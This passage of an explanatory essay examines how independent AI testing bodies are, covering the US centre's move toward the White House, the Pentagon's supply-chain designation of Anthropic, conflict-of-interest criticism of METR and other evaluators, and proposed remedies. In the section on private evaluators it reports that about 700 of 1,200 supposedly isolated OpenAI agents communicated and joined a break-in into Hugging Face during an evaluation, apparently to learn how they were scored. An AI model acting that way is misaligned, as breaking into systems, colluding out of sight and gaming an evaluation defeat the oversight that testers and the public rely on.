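Being closer to the White House may help a testing body get results to the president sooner, but it may also let testers know which results the president would welcome before they have written anything. Publishing on a fixed schedule that the White House cannot change would keep the first effect without the second. The US centre stopped publishing in the same year that it moved closer to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings. The order to stop publishing is good evidence of muting, but nobody has produced evidence that an official changed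 a result.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers also run oversight, and Burns reportedly lost the job over a dispute about whether a developer may keep that power when its customer is the military. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "any lawful purpose", and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused.

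Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about two versions of that label. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

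The government's worry is reasonable for an army. A general planning an operation needs to know that the software will not stop carrying out instructions halfway through because the supplier has changed its mind. But every developer can influence its own models by training them, so if the ability alone is the risk, it applies to Anthropic's competitors as well. Anthropic differed from them in having said openly which uses it would not accept, which is why its supporters call the designation a punishment. The government has also not treated the danger as absolute. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while the designation was in force.

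A company that enforces any lawful rule has also taken a position, though a defender of separation may see the Pentagon's position as the simple thesis put into practice, with the company supplying the machinery and an elected government choosing the rules. The company's position is that its customer's lawyers should decide which rules are acceptable, and people who trust the government and people who fear it will not agree that this is neutral. The ruling also makes it riskier for other developers to keep a say over how governments use their models, whatever limits they want.

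### The dispute over private evaluators

If government testers are too close to politicians, private ones might do better. The best known is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. It investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn. It also reports many questions about the field's independence.

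Some of those questions concern family and career. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

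METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have built these models are well qualified to test them. This is a fair defence of hiring former employees but a weaker answer about the marriage, since a reader may wonder whether anyone discussed the board seat during the investigation.

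Critics on the political right have a broader complaint about AI safety groups. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to the researchers who advised social media companies about disinformation, whom it regards as censors posing as neutral experts. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. It also describes a loop in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalism about those incidents, and the resulting fear leads to demands for more evaluators.

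The foundation is right that whoever defines "safe" for a chatbot gains some control over what it may say, and some people have moved from regulating online speech to advising AI companies. Its argument is much weaker where it relies on a chief executive's opinions. A person's view of immigration has no obvious bearing on a test of whether a model can break into a server, though it might matter for a test of political speech.

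Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, attacks the same organisations for a different reason. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces who funds the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and where their staff used to work. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. The head of a third evaluator, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, a university centre with effective altruist funding and an effective altruist charity. In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

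Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid oil company inspectors. The comparison is effective, but the link is less direct than it sounds, because the donors and the AI companies are separate and sometimes want different things. A donor who fears that AI will kill everyone may want harsher evaluators than the companies do.

### Funding and staff compared with results

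None of these facts about money and careers shows that an evaluator got a result wrong. Bak-Coleman does not claim to have found a slanted test, and says the argument is more about structure and public trust than about anyone's intentions.

Other fields show what evidence of slanting would look like. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review that Bak-Coleman links to, Lundh and colleagues compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. A reader could not have found this pattern by examining a single study, because each might look sound.

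Researchers would need about 200 assessments from each kind of evaluator to detect a gap of that size reliably, which is probably far more than exist. The lack of proven slant in AI evaluations is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Having two evaluators with different backers run the same test on the same model would be quicker. They could also score each other's transcripts without knowing whose they were, much as pathologists re-read the slides in the dioxin study.

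The critics also expect errors in opposite directions. Evaluators would exaggerate danger to gain power if the Foundation for Freedom Online is right, but would play it down if they are too friendly with the industry, as Bak-Coleman fears. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, so they count a little against the charge of friendliness. But someone who suspects METR of spreading alarm would expect alarming numbers. A third party would have to count the agents again to decide between the two criticisms.

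A count of agents is easier to check than a judgment about their motives. METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, but another team could read the same records and disagree. An evaluator's background is more likely to affect conclusions like this one.

### What each remedy would protect

Several people have proposed ways to make testers more independent. They disagree about whom the testers need protection from.

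| Proposal | Mainly protects testers from | Leaves them exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| A law setting out the US centre's duties | Neglect or abolition by a hostile administration | The officials who choose its director |
| A clearinghouse that assigns auditors | The company being tested | Whoever controls the clearinghouse |
| An industry standards body | Daily direction by politicians | The companies that belong to it |
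| Evaluators embedded in companies | A company's choice of what to show outsiders | A company's power to end their access |

Congress has considered the first of these in the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write the centre's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a charity with roots in effective altruism, so it belongs to the network that Bak-Coleman criticises. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do less to prevent sudden changes of director, especially since *Trump v. Slaughter* reduced Congress's power to protect agency heads. A legal duty to publish a summary of every test within, say, 60 days would address what happened in June more directly.

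The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that AI companies either test their own models or choose who tests them. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to models, and support them with fees from companies that opt in.

Random assignment is probably the most valuable part. Suppose there are five accredited auditors, and four would fail a model while one would pass it. A company that chooses its own auditor can find the lenient one and pass every time. With random assignment, it passes one time in five. The lenient auditor also stops winning all the business, so the others have less reason to relax their standards. Honest auditors can differ about borderline cases, so random assignment helps even when no one is corrupt.

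The federation accepts that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made neutral federal agencies harder to maintain, and it wants Congress to give the government the job of overseeing private auditors instead. The political risk then falls on the body that oversees the auditors. The federation cites as a precedent the board that oversees the firms that audit public companies. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints that board, removed its chair in 2021, a few months after Biden took office, and the next chair left at the commission's request in 2025, after Trump returned. A new president could put similar pressure on an AI clearinghouse and so influence every auditor at once, much as Peterson's incoming leader inherits a system of review. Companies that dislike the clearinghouse could also decline to opt in.

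In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body to set standards for the most advanced AI, according to the Ukrainian news article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. FINRA's staff are not government employees, so a White House that disliked an AI version could not simply reassign that body's staff.

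The obvious weakness is that the companies would be paying for their own regulator. A handful of developers would also dominate it, whereas FINRA has thousands of member firms and no single one can easily control it. Its standards might suit the largest companies better than small ones or developers who give their models away. Government supervision could limit this, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA by approving its rules, but it would give politicians influence over the body again. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body with serious powers might face the same requirement.

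The White House prefers less formal self-policing. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Competitors would be motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and copy what they saw.

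The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its open letter sets conditions for these "embedded evaluators", including that companies rely on people who are "meaningfully independent". An embedded evaluator could see models before release and notice problems that a company would not tell a visiting evaluator about. Bak-Coleman points out that the idea resembles the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

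The nuclear inspectors have protections that a private evaluator would lack. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which moves them to another plant after at most seven years to keep them from becoming too attached to the people around them. A plant's owner cannot remove them for writing a critical report. The commission gets most of its money from fees on the industry, but industry money does not by itself destroy independence if the payer can't withhold it. Even so, the inspectors are only partly protected from politics. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners they work for.

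An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also stop admitting them. METR refuses company money, but it still needs access to models that only the companies have. A law or a long contract could guarantee access for several years and bar a company from ending it over an unwelcome finding.

Someone would still have to decide who counts as independent. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. Reasonable people will disagree about that. A conservative may care most about a chief executive's views on borders, and a socialist about a spouse on OpenAI's board. METR could ask people of both views, as in Stray's survey of approval, and let an evaluator that its critics trust repeat a sample of its tests.
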